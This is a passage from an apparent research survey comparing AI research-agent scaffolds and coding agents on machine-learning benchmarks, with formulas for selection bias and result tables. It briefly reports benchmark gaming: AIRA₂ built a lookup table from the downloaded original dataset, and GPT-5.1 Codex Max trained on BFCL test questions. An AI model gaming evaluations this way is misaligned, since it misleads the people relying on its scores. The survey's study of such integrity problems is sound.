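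overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution. If σ is 2 points and half the variance is noise, the top score among 20 candidates (κ ≈ 1.87) is about 1.9 points too high, and the top score among 200 is about 2.7 points too high. Running ten times as many experiments therefore adds less than one point of error, while halving the noise would remove much more.

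Conventional automated machine learning, which tries many models without a language model writing the code, shows a smaller version of the same effect. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the accuracy gap between the candidate with the best test score and the one that validation data would have picked. The gap grew with the computing budget but reached only 0.27 percentage points. The tasks differ from AIRA₂'s, but the result supports the view that a large selection gap has a more serious cause than repeated use of the same validation data.

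*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) extends the argument to systems that improve agents automatically. It proposes that such systems can already produce useful changes and that the bottleneck is identifying them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the typical noise was 3.5 to 4.0 percentage points for all three models in the study, so a real improvement of two points could easily go unnoticed. In *FML-bench*, by contrast, the gap between validation and test scores had no significant correlation with final results on the nine "dense" tasks. All the strategies there shared one scoring system, so the comparison did not have the inconsistency that AIRA₂ fixes.

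Hidden scoring also can't stop an agent from finding the answers elsewhere. On AIRS-Bench, AIRA₂ beat the published record on 11 of 20 tasks, but when the researchers read its code, they found only six of those results free of integrity problems. On a task with questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, extracted the answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score, compared with the published record of 0.78. Four of the six clean results were on predicting the properties of molecules.

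### Do specialised roles help?

AIRA₂'s workers all do the same job, unlike the agents in a role-based pipeline. No published test appears to compare a single agent, using the same model at equal cost, with R&D-Agent, Agent Laboratory or the pipeline in MLR-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended research projects.

The closest evidence on whether R&D-Agent benefits from separate research and development roles is its medal rate with o1-preview, which was 5.5 points higher than the rate the original MLE-bench study reported for AIDE. The separate roles could explain that lead, but so could better prompts or, as with AIDE in AIRA-dojo, better infrastructure.

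*Agent Laboratory* (2025) had ten PhD students rate 15 papers that its pipeline wrote using three models. The agents' roles stayed fixed, so the ratings compare models and don't measure what the "PhD", "Postdoc" and "Professor" agents add. A separate test of its coding component on MLE-bench doesn't measure that either. The ratings do show how hard it is to score a full research pipeline. An automated reviewer gave the papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while the students gave them 3.8. The reviewer also ranked the three models in the opposite order, with GPT-4o first and o1-preview last. The differences between models were small, but a search guided by that reviewer could easily have favoured the wrong papers.

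The October 2025 version of *FML-bench* ran The AI Scientist's staged pipeline and AIDE with the same two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The AI Scientist with Gemini had the best result on four of eight tasks and AIDE with Gemini on two. The two agents' costs can't be compared because AIDE didn't record its token use.

Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, tested roles more directly, using a version of Karpathy's training program. They compared three arrangements:

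- One agent proposed and tested a single change per round.
- Three subagents each tested a change, and a coordinator tried to merge the successful ones.
- Experts in network architecture, optimisation and efficiency edited the same program in turn, six edits in all, before one training run.

The single agent soon stopped improving. With five-minute training runs, the subagents found seven improvements in 50 rounds and the experts found three. The experts' changes were more varied and often combined several ideas, but their code crashed more often because each expert could break something an earlier one had written. The subagents kept making similar changes, such as shrinking the same part of the network.

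However, the subagents had a large advantage in computing time. They could use up to four training runs per round, while the single agent had one, so fifty rounds allowed up to 200 experiments instead of 50. The coordinator and the engineer agent that repaired the experts' crashes also ran on GLM-4.7, while the single agent used GLM-4.6V. The study suggests that experts would do better on complex changes with more time, but it tested only one program.

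In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents with a coordinator outperformed Claude Code. The coordinator in this system, Arbor, keeps a tree of hypotheses and sends each one to a separate executor for testing. It turns each result into a short lesson and passes the relevant lessons to later executors. With Claude Opus 4.6, 48 hours and token budgets of similar size, Arbor beat Claude Code on all six tasks, though the margins were small on the two model-training tasks. Arbor cut the number of steps needed to train a small language model from 3,325 to 3,237.5, while Claude Code needed 3,287.5. On the other task, Arbor reached a loss of 1.028 and Claude Code reached 1.033.

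Arbor had an advantage over Claude Code in this comparison because it accepted a new version only if that version scored higher on the test data. Claude Code had no such check. Arbor used the test data repeatedly during its search, so its final test scores are probably somewhat inflated. Its lead on Terminal-Bench, 77.4% against 71.7%, is a difference of three of the 53 test tasks.

On MLE-bench Lite, Jin and colleagues also removed parts of Arbor. The full system won medals on 18 of 22 tasks. Replacing the tree with a flat list reduced the number to 14, and keeping the tree but not passing lessons up it reduced the number to 12. Each result seems to come from a single run of the benchmark, so the difference between 14 and 12 means little. The drop from 18 to 12 is more convincing and suggests that a record of past experiments helps mainly if later agents receive the lessons from it.

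General studies of multi-agent systems report mixed results. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of planner, executor and critic on household tasks in a text-based simulation. With equal numbers of model calls, the team's success rate was 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference indistinguishable from chance. The team still only tied when it had two to three times as much computing power. *PACE* (2026) reanalysed a study in which several agents debated the answers to multi-step questions. With the same number of thinking tokens, a single agent did about as well as the debating agents at 500 tokens and slightly better from 1,000 to 10,000.

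*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found the opposite on a test of academic questions. With similar computing power, debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than sampling several answers from one model and taking the most common, and a layered combination of several models scored 2.7 points higher. None of these tasks involves running experiments for hours, so the results provide little evidence about research pipelines, beyond showing the need to match computing power before attributing gains to the agents' roles.

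### Teams and independent agents at equal budgets

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful equal-budget test so far, in which agents had no assigned roles. The agents ran the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B in Codex on 12 tasks. Two were machine learning problems, and the others included balancing the load in a large network and speeding up GPU programs. Each agent worked for 12 hours, either alone or in a team of ten with a shared forum, where members could post what they had tried and how it had scored.

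On the task of classifying the nodes of a graph, a team of ten agents averaged 79.0 out of 100, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten working alone. Teams beat the best of ten independent agents on eight of the 12 tasks. With a budget of 100 agents, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 independent agents on ten tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The exceptions were one GPU program and the other machine learning task, choosing the most useful examples to label, where independent agents led by only 1.6%.

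The comparison is close because 100 independent agents give 100 chances of a lucky result and ten teams give only ten. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected best of N = μ + σ × a

where a is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.51 for N = 100 and 1.54 for N = 10. On the graph task, individual agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams had 79.0 and 8.5:

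100 agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7

10 teams: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1

The predicted lead for teams is about 13%, and the measured lead was 17%. Sharing results raised the average enough to outweigh the smaller number of attempts.

Ten teams of ten agents scored 8% to 30% higher than a single team of 100 on the four tasks where the researchers tried the larger team. Agents in a team tend to copy its best solution. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a new best solution within ten minutes of its appearance. Copying spreads good ideas quickly, but it can also make a large team settle on one approach too soon.

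Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned the work and collected the reports. On all three tasks they reported, the managed teams did worse than both the forum teams and independent agents. On a task about locating the source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the forum teams' average of 76.5. Agents in the managed teams had to wait for the manager and learned about each other's findings only through it.

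Arbor did better with a similar structure, so a central coordinator isn't always harmful. The difference might come from Arbor's stronger model or its explicit procedure for passing lessons on. Its baseline was also a single Claude Code session rather than the best of several. AIRA₂ avoids the problem with a central program that follows a fixed formula and never keeps a free worker waiting for a decision.

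Agents could check their real scores on all 12 tasks, so the attempt that looked best out of 100 was actually the best. With noisy validation scores, the attempt that looked best would often have scored well by luck. The benefit of teams also depends on the model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams added little on tasks that a single agent already did well, but still helped on harder ones.

### Sharing failures

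Agents can also save time by sharing what went wrong. When a script crashes, AIDE gives the error message only to the step that tries to repair it, so another branch of the tree can later make the same mistake and use more of the budget repairing it.

*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) added a shared list of failures to AIDE. When a script crashes, the scaffold records the type of error and its cause, along with any later repair that works. It adds the list to every new prompt. One entry bans an outdated setting in LightGBM, a library for decision trees, and gives the replacement.

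They tested this in August 2026 by running GPT-5-mini ten times on each of nine competitions with tabular data. Each run had two hours on 22 processor cores.

| AIDE with GPT-5-mini | Original | With shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a valid submission | 73 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Gold-medal runs | 22 | 38 |
| Attempts that repeated a known bug | 46% | 7.8% |
| Attempts that ran without error | 54.7% | 79.0% |

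ML-Master, another tree-search scaffold, improved from 18 golds to 29. It had already produced valid submissions in every run, so the benefit isn't limited to preventing complete failure. However, most of the added golds came from two competitions, one accounting for ten of AIDE's 16 and the other for ten of ML-Master's 11. Average scores on most of the other tasks changed little.

The result seems to conflict with Toledo and colleagues' finding that removing AIDE's summary of past attempts made almost no difference, but the two kinds of memory hold different information. An exact note about an incompatible setting can prevent a crash that a summary of earlier designs and scores may not. Each repeated bug also uses up a larger share of a two-hour limit than of a 24-hour one. The new version made one other change, abandoning any branch whose script timed out or produced an empty log, and the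 published comparison doesn't separate the effect of that rule from the effect of the shared list.

Some of the study's other gains also came from avoiding failed runs. Instructions to spend more time tuning settings raised AIDE's average score on one competition by 0.39. Without those instructions, four of AIDE's ten runs had failed and the other six averaged 0.969. Counting the failures as zero gives an average of 0.58, so getting every run to finish accounts for essentially the whole gain. A version of the intervention that rewarded tuning during the search made ML-Master worse in some cases by pushing it towards code that crashed.

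Au and colleagues also changed how AIDE chooses between branches. The new rule, Thompson sampling, favours branches that have done well but sometimes tries those with little evidence. It cut runs without a result from 33 to 15 out of 90, but the best scores barely changed. Au and colleagues tested AIDE only with GPT-5-mini, because repeating the study with a frontier model would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. A stronger model might make fewer of these mistakes, leaving less wasted time to recover.

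## Can a general coding agent match a purpose-built research scaffold?

A general coding agent can read files, run commands and fix its own errors, but it has no search tree, population of solutions or assigned roles. Brilliantov and colleagues, at EPFL and Apple, ran the closest test so far of whether such an agent is enough for machine learning research. They started with a model that could only write text, added one part at a time, then compared the resulting agent with four published research scaffolds.

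The study used agents built on OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that works with models from many companies. It tested only models with downloadable weights, so it doesn't cover Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's closed GPT models. Most tests used GLM 5.2, and some used Kimi K3, the DeepSeek V4 models or the smaller Gemma 4 31B. Each agent had one A100 GPU, 12 processor cores and 144 GB of memory. The main tests of individual parts used 29 MLE-bench tasks, with three or four 24-hour runs per task.

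### A shell instead of a chat window

The first test compared two ways of producing one solution within six hours. In the "Chat" version, the scaffold gave the model the task description and a preview of the data, and the model replied with a complete script. If the script failed, the scaffold sent back the error message and the model tried again. This is close to what AIDE does in a single step. In the "Oneshot" version, the model worked inside OpenCode, where it could explore the data and run short tests before one full training run. It also wrote a description of its solution for later sessions to read.

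Giving the model a shell and a file system had the largest effect in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 improved a lot, and even Gemma 4 31B did better. The final releases of DeepSeek V4 clearly improved, but the preview releases gained almost nothing. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect the final releases were trained more on coding-agent work.

A similar change had little or no effect in AIRA₂, but AIRA₂ ran a long search in which later steps could repair earlier errors. The Chat version had six hours and no such search.

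### Search policies around a coding agent

Next, the researchers ran a series of Oneshot sessions for a total of 24 hours. They tried four rules for where each session should start:

- **Chain** continues from the latest solution.
- **Greedy** continues from the solution with the best validation score.
- **UCB1** also favours solutions that the search has rarely extended.
- **Best-of-N** starts from scratch every time.

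UCB1 resembles the Monte Carlo tree search that Toledo and colleagues used. It picks the solution v with the highest value of

value(v) = r(v) / (V − 1) + 0.75 × √( ln(V + 1) / (C(v) + 1) )

where V is the number of solutions so far and C(v) is the number built directly on v. The term r(v) is the rank of the best score in v's branch, counting up from 0 for the worst. Toledo and colleagues used the branch's average score instead.

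The table gives percentile ranks for GLM 5.2 after 24 hours. Its last row is a single long session, described below.

| Rule | Submitted solution (95% interval) | Best solution found | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.2 (61.2–67.1) | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| Chain | 64.7 (62.0–67.4) | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Greedy | 66.2 (63.4–68.7) | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 (64.3–69.4) | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| One long session | 69.3 (66.7–71.8) | 71.2 | 1.9 |

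The four search rules' results largely overlap. In task-by-task comparisons, the biggest difference was UCB1's 2.7-point lead over Best-of-N (95% interval −1.4 to 6.6). That rules out a large advantage for Best-of-N, but UCB1 could still be several points better.

Brilliantov and colleagues explain the result by arguing that the coding agent already does much of the searching. Except under Best-of-N, each session begins with earlier code, a description of the method and its score, and the model decides whether to refine that method or replace it. The search rule, which picks the starting point, therefore has less influence. It may also have too few choices to make much difference, since a session could last up to six hours and a 24-hour run might contain as few as four.

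### The remaining selection gap

Best-of-N found solutions as good as those from the long session, but it often didn't submit the best one it had found. Its selection gap of 6.8 points is larger than any difference between the search rules. The researchers suggest that it chose badly because each independent session split the data its own way, so the scores weren't comparable. A single session can use the same split throughout.

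They tried three remedies in 12-hour Best-of-N runs, where the gap was 5.4 points:

| Version | Submitted solution | Best solution found | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict validation instructions | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Shared starting code with one data split | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |
| Validation labels hidden from the agent | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |

Sharing the starting code closed most of the gap, but mainly because the agents found worse solutions. None of the remedies clearly improved the submitted result.

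Hidden labels helped much less here than in AIRA₂. In AIRA₂, the scores also guided the search, so a false score could mislead the agents for days, while these sessions were independent and a false score could only affect the final choice. Hiding labels also left less training data, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit.

### One session for 24 hours

The researchers then removed the outer search altogether. Their agent, Malena, runs as one OpenCode session for the full 24 hours. Whenever the model ends its turn early, the scaffold sends a short message with the time remaining and an instruction to continue. Malena also has tools for registering submissions, checking the time and hardware, and running jobs in the background.

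Malena won medals in 59.4% of runs, 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more than the four search rules. All four differences were statistically significant. Its lead in percentile rank was significant over Chain and Best-of-N, but not over Greedy or UCB1.

Further additions did not clearly help, and some did harm:

- **Scheduled reminders of the time** lowered the percentile rank by 5.5 points, possibly because they interrupted the model's work.
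- **Subagents for delegated tasks** produced no significant change.
- **Three agents working separately on the same machine** found slightly better solutions, but were worse at picking which one to submit, so the final score hardly changed.
- **Three agents that could message each other** scored 7.6 percentile points lower than one agent, and their medal rate was 22.4 points lower.

The two tests with three agents used 14 harder tasks, and all three agents shared one GPU, so the results provide little evidence about teams with more hardware, such as AIRA₂'s eight workers.

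Removing the background-job tool made no significant difference, but the medal rate fell by 8.9 points when the time and hardware tool was removed too. Agents apparently struggle to keep track of time during a 24-hour run.

A long session may also outgrow the context window. To test the effect, the researchers cut GLM 5.2's window from a million tokens to 64,000 on ten difficult tasks. The software then summarised the session's history an average of 9.5 times per run. The medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0% and the percentile rank from 77.1 to 73.5, but the intervals overlapped. Losing most of the detailed history may hurt performance, but it didn't cause performance to collapse.

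### Malena against four research scaffolds

The four rivals were built for machine learning or scientific research. MLEvolve runs a tree search with separate model calls for each step. Arbor has a coordinator that assigns ideas to other agents. AiScientist uses one main conversation, supported by subagents and written logs, and ScienceFlow runs one or more exploratory workers. Each pairing had 24 hours on the same hardware for each of 30 tasks. The table gives percentile rank, followed by medal rate:

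| Scaffold | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 72.8 / 60.0% | 69.7 / 62.5% | 58.5 / 44.4% | 32.4 / 17.8% |
| Arbor | 68.5 / 60.0% | 59.3 / 45.8% | 61.2 / 50.0% | — |
| AiScientist | 64.2 / 52.2% | 61.4 / 47.1% | 59.1 / 45.6% | 33.0 / 20.0% |
| MLEvolve | 63.9 / 50.0% | 54.3 / 39.2% | 42.5 / 26.7% | 42.9 / 22.2% |
| ScienceFlow | — | 47.6 / 24.4% | 50.0 / 34.4% | — |

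With GLM 5.2, Malena beat all four scaffolds on both percentile rank and medals, and every difference was significant. With Kimi K3, it had a significantly higher percentile rank than the three scaffolds it was compared with, but tied with Arbor on medals. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor and AiScientist scored slightly higher than Malena, but the differences could be due to chance. With Gemma 4 31B, MLEvolve clearly beat Malena, by 10.5 percentile points.

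Malena beat MLEvolve partly because it was better at choosing which solution to submit. With GLM 5.2, its lead was 15.4 points for submitted solutions but only 6.7 for the best solutions found. Its lead over Arbor was about 10.5 points on either measure, so that lead came from finding better solutions.

The researchers also tested the agents on 40 tasks from NatureBench, with eight hours per task. With GLM 5.2, Malena surpassed the published result in 21.7% of runs, AiScientist in 17.5% and MLEvolve in 10.8%. With Kimi K3, the rates were 26.7% for Malena, 27.1% for AiScientist and 11.7% for MLEvolve. These scores count the best attempt in each run, which favours agents that test more solutions. MLEvolve typically checked its score eight times per run, about half as often as the other two.

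To see why the simple agent did well, the researchers examined its code throughout the runs. On a task to identify individual whales from photographs, Malena chose a two-stage method within its first 17 recorded versions and kept it for the remaining 63. It then improved the method by changing the network, image size and thresholds while reusing the same data and validation code. Across ten tasks, it moved towards combining several networks late in the run, but it also used about as many unusual techniques as MLEvolve. These records show that the model can organise a search without an outer program, though they don't prove that this is why it scored higher.

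### How fair was the comparison?

The researchers built Malena, but they also tried to set up the other scaffolds properly. They fixed faults that stopped MLEvolve and ScienceFlow from working with GLM 5.2, and tested different settings for several of the rival scaffolds.

In one of those tests, lowering DeepSeek V4 Flash's reasoning effort from the original maximum to medium raised MLEvolve's medal rate on ten tasks from 0% to 25%. At maximum effort, the model spent so long on each step that it produced only 18.5 solutions per run, compared with 62.8 at medium. The researchers attribute the problem to this model's unusually long reasoning. They used medium effort for it in the main comparison but kept the maximum for GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, for which they don't report the same test.

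Malena is also more than an unmodified coding agent, because its prompt contains advice for machine learning competitions and its scaffold stops the model from quitting early. The study shows that a general coding agent with a thin layer of research software can match much more elaborate scaffolds, but not that opening OpenCode and pasting in a task would work as well.

### Claude Code and Codex against simpler loops

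Commercial coding agents have had far more engineering work than a basic ReAct loop. In February 2026, METR tested whether this work improves an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent can complete about half the time. It compared Claude Code with ReAct using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5. Preliminary tests had suggested that, of METR's two default scaffolds, ReAct was better for Opus 4.5 and Triframe was better for GPT-5.

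METR estimated the uncertainty by resampling the results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier tests of Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had found no major improvement either.

Raising the token limit barely changed Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code, according to a preliminary METR result. Opus 4.5 originally had 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million, and the products might have needed more than the simpler scaffolds. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising near the 8 million limit, so METR repeated that test with 32 million.

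The transcripts show the agents making several avoidable mistakes, including sticking to a poor plan, addressing an absent user, and sometimes wasting limited resources. One task allowed only a fixed number of queries to a function. In several runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of these queries in an automated script that did not print the results, so the queries gave it no information.

METR cautioned that its versions of the two products were still rough, and that instructions not to give up early might have helped moderately. GPT-5-Codex might also work better in Codex than the general GPT-5 model does. METR doubted that this would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be substantial.

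These results also provide little evidence about day-long machine learning experiments. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks rather than open-ended research, and many have a definite correct answer. Triframe and ReAct are general scaffolds too, so the test shows only that the commercial products had no clear advantage over simpler general designs.

### A doubled score on CORE-Bench

A December 2025 test on CORE-Bench produced a very different result. The benchmark gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper, and the agent must get the code running and answer questions about the results. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models under common scaffolds, had reported 42% for Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5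 with Claude Code)*, the team confirmed a score of 78% under the original grading.

Corrected grading raised the score again, to 95%. The team accepted correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected on eight tasks, for example because of tiny rounding differences. It also removed one task that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online.

Changing the scaffold therefore accounted for 36 points of the 53-point rise, and correcting the benchmark accounted for the other 17. Comparing 42% with 95% would overstate the scaffold's effect, because the corrections might also have raised CORE-Agent's score. The team didn't report a corrected score for that agent.

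The effect varied widely between models:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 41% | about −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

Opus 4.1 scores nine points higher than Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, but about 37 points lower with Claude Code. Switching scaffolds therefore changes the gap between the two models by about 46 points, which is more than it changes any one model's score.

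The team was unsure why, but suggested that the Claude 4.5 models may have had training that suits Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped older models but hindered newer ones. Both could be true. CORE-Bench is also less open-ended than MLE-bench, because the code already exists and the answers are known. The code for each paper runs in under 45 minutes, so the benchmark rewards careful debugging more than planning a long series of experiments.

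### The same model in two coding agents

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to open-ended research. It gives the agent a small language model that has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and ten hours on one H100 GPU to improve the model's score on a chosen test. The agent must find its own training data and write all the code. The benchmark uses four small models and seven tests, on subjects including mathematics, programming and medical advice. The weighted average score was 7.5% for the starting models and 51.1% for the instruction-following versions released by their makers.

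Three of the models they tested as agents ran both in their maker's own tool and in OpenCode:

| Model | Maker's tool | Score in maker's tool (%) | Score in OpenCode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Codex | 19.7 ± 2.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 18.1 ± 2.4 | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 17.1 ± 4.5 | 17.3 |

The scores in the first column are averages of three runs, with standard deviations, while each OpenCode score comes from one run. If OpenCode's scores vary about as much between runs, chance could easily explain Gemini's 3-point difference but is unlikely to explain GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 12-point difference.

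In OpenCode, GPT-5.1 Codex Max barely improved on the untrained models, and it made them worse at programming. Some of its low scores could be penalties for cheating, because the benchmark gives a run the untrained model's score if an automated judge detects cheating. In Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the test questions for BFCL, the function-calling test, and in OpenCode its BFCL score exactly matched that of the untrained models. But BFCL accounts for only about two points of the 12-point gap between the two tools.

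Opus 4.5 did equally well in both tools, but model usage for the full benchmark cost about $250 in OpenCode, compared with $420 in the other. Some models do poorly even in a good tool. Qwen3 Max scored 7.4% in Claude Code, no better than doing nothing, and many of its runs ended within three hours without a usable trained model.

### Two results in favour of research scaffolds

In November 2026, a purpose-built scaffold outscored a general coding agent on the same benchmark. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that, with GLM-5.2 as the model, its own scaffold scored 39.0% and Claude Code scored 31.7%. The scaffold with GLM-5.2 even outscored Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 36.2%.

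TrainExplorer starts with a library of more than 300 papers on training language models. A planning agent uses the library to list promising methods. One agent then proposes an experiment, another writes and runs the code, and a third analyses the result. Each experiment changes only one part of the training process, so the agents can tell what caused any improvement.

These rules appear to address a weakness of coding agents. Rank and colleagues had found that agents nearly always used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and then kept adjusting that method. In *TrainExplorer*, the new scaffold changed its training objective or data source from one training run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. With one of the small models, removing the planning stage lowered the score from 37.8% to 32.5%, and removing the one-change rule lowered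 it to 34.2%.

TrainExplorer's 7.3-point lead over Claude Code calls for some caution. The coding agents' scores came from published PostTrainBench results, so the systems weren't all run under identical conditions. Each final model was scored three times, but that doesn't measure how much results vary between complete runs. Nearly half of the lead comes from BFCL, on which TrainExplorer scored 92.0% and Claude Code 47.9%, and the same agent's BFCL scores can differ greatly between runs. Still, TrainExplorer did better than Claude Code on all seven tests.

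Another scaffold, AutoTrainess, shows a similar pattern. It gives the agent explicit procedures for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation, according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026). With GPT-5.4, it scored 26.9%, against 19.0% for Codex. About two-thirds of that lead comes from BFCL.

TrainExplorer's developers built it on top of Claude Code, so it isn't really an alternative to a coding agent. The result suggests that research knowledge and rules for controlled experiments can improve a coding agent. Most of the additions in Brilliantov and colleagues' study instead changed how the agent organised its work. They also tested eight written guides to machine learning strategy and found no significant gain, but those guides gave general advice rather than methods from hundreds of papers.

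### When the older general agent wins

Purpose-built scaffolds can also do badly outside the tasks they were designed for. *InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested MLAB, AIDE and CodeAct (the agent design behind OpenHands) with DeepSeek-v3.1 on ten difficult tasks from machine learning, science and engineering. Each agent had up to 12 hours per run, and its best valid result from three runs counted.

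They measured how far each agent fell below the best human solution, as a share of that solution's score. A result of −0.45 means 45% lower. No agent beat the human best on any task, and MLAB came closest on average:

| Scaffold | Tasks with a valid result | Published average | Average with failures as −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB | 7 | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| CodeAct | 6 | −0.69 | −0.81 |
| AIDE | 5 | −0.64 | −0.82 |

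The published averages leave out failed tasks, so they cover different tasks for each agent. The last column corrects this by scoring invalid solutions as zero, following the benchmark's definition. MLAB still comes first, and it did better than AIDE on three of the four tasks where both produced a valid result.

This reverses the order that Chan and colleagues found on MLE-bench with GPT-4o, where AIDE was far ahead of MLAB. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AIDE and CodeAct were worse at handling complicated files and tools. AIDE's single-script design suits Kaggle tasks better than tasks where a solution has to fit into a larger codebase. The exact ranking is uncertain because the comparison uses ten tasks and only the best of three runs. The models and tasks also differ from those in the earlier study.

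### Why the results disagree

The studies seem to disagree partly because they compared Claude Code with different scaffolds. Three of them tested Opus 4.5, which did about as well in Claude Code as in METR's ReAct loop or OpenCode, but nearly twice as well in Claude Code as in CORE-Agent. ReAct and OpenCode let the model choose its next action freely, while CORE-Agent gives it more detailed instructions. The tasks also differed, so this comparison can't prove that the instructions caused the weaker results in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, so CORE-Agent wasn't simply a bad scaffold.

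**Training inside a particular tool** could explain why some models lose so much when they move to another. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, a model specialised for Codex, lost 12 points in OpenCode, while the general GPT-5 gained nothing from Codex in METR's test. But Opus 4.5 lost nothing when it moved from Claude Code to OpenCode, so a model that does well in one tool doesn't always depend on it. The DeepSeek V4 results suggest that training with tools can also improve a model's work in another developer's coding agent. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by running a general model and its specialised version in both Codex and a simple loop.

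**Interactive design** is a separate problem, because coding agents return control to the user even when no user is present. On PostTrainBench, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three of the ten hours available. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before ten.

Malena avoids this by telling the model to continue whenever it stops. Brilliantov and colleagues didn't test Malena without that message, so we don't know how much the message affects performance. The timing of messages may also matter, because scheduled reminders during the work made the agent perform worse.

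## How much of the measured failure belongs to the scaffold rather than the model?

Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score nearly doubled when it moved from CORE-Agent to Claude Code, so many of its failures in CORE-Agent weren't due to the model alone. Researchers use three measures to try to divide failures between model and scaffold. **Explained variation** is the share of the variation in agents' scores that is associated with the scaffold. **Removed failures** is the share of a model's failures that disappear in a better scaffold. **Remaining failures** is the share of attempts that still fail in the best scaffold tested.

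These measures can give very different answers for the same results. Explained variation only compares agents with each other, so it leaves out failures they all share. If every agent fails the same 40 tasks out of 100, those tasks add nothing to the differences between agents. The other two measures count failures directly, but they depend on which scaffolds the researchers tried.

### Two models in two scaffolds

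*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks from published machine learning research. For each task, the agent gets a paper, its code repository, the dataset and the published result, which it has to beat. The tasks include classifying images, forecasting traffic and predicting whether a drug is toxic. The repositories are much messier than a Kaggle task, with missing packages and unfamiliar layouts.

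The plain scaffold, Modular, is adapted from the one METR used for RE-Bench and works much like a ReAct loop. The search scaffold, ARG, keeps a tree of solutions, as AIDE does, and prompts the model to analyse failed attempts before trying to fix them.

Each agent had one H100 GPU and made four attempts of up to six hours each at every task. In a second test, it made two attempts of up to 12 hours each. An attempt succeeded if it beat the published result by any margin.

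| Model | Time limit | Plain scaffold (%) | Search scaffold (%) | Change (points) | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 hours | 24.5 | 30.2 | +5.7 | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 6 hours | 9.4 | 33.9 | +24.5 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 hours | 22.9 | 19.8 | −3.1 | None |
| GPT-5 | 12 hours | 15.6 | 49.0 | +33.4 | 40% |

The last column divides the change by the plain scaffold's failure rate:

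failures removed = (search − plain) / (100 − plain)

For GPT-5 with six hours, that is 24.5 / 90.6, or about 27%. This is a net figure, because GPT-5 did worse with the search scaffold on two of the 48 tasks.

In the six-hour runs, the scaffold's effect was 18.8 points larger for GPT-5 than for Claude. Based on the task-by-task results, this difference has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's gain of 5.7 points has a standard error of about 6 points and could easily be due to chance.

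Which model scores higher also depends on the scaffold, as it did on PaperBench. Claude led GPT-5 by 15.1 points in the plain scaffold, while GPT-5 led by 3.7 points in the search scaffold. The 3.7-point lead is too small to be reliable, but it grew to 29.2 points in the 12-hour runs.

### Three answers from four scores

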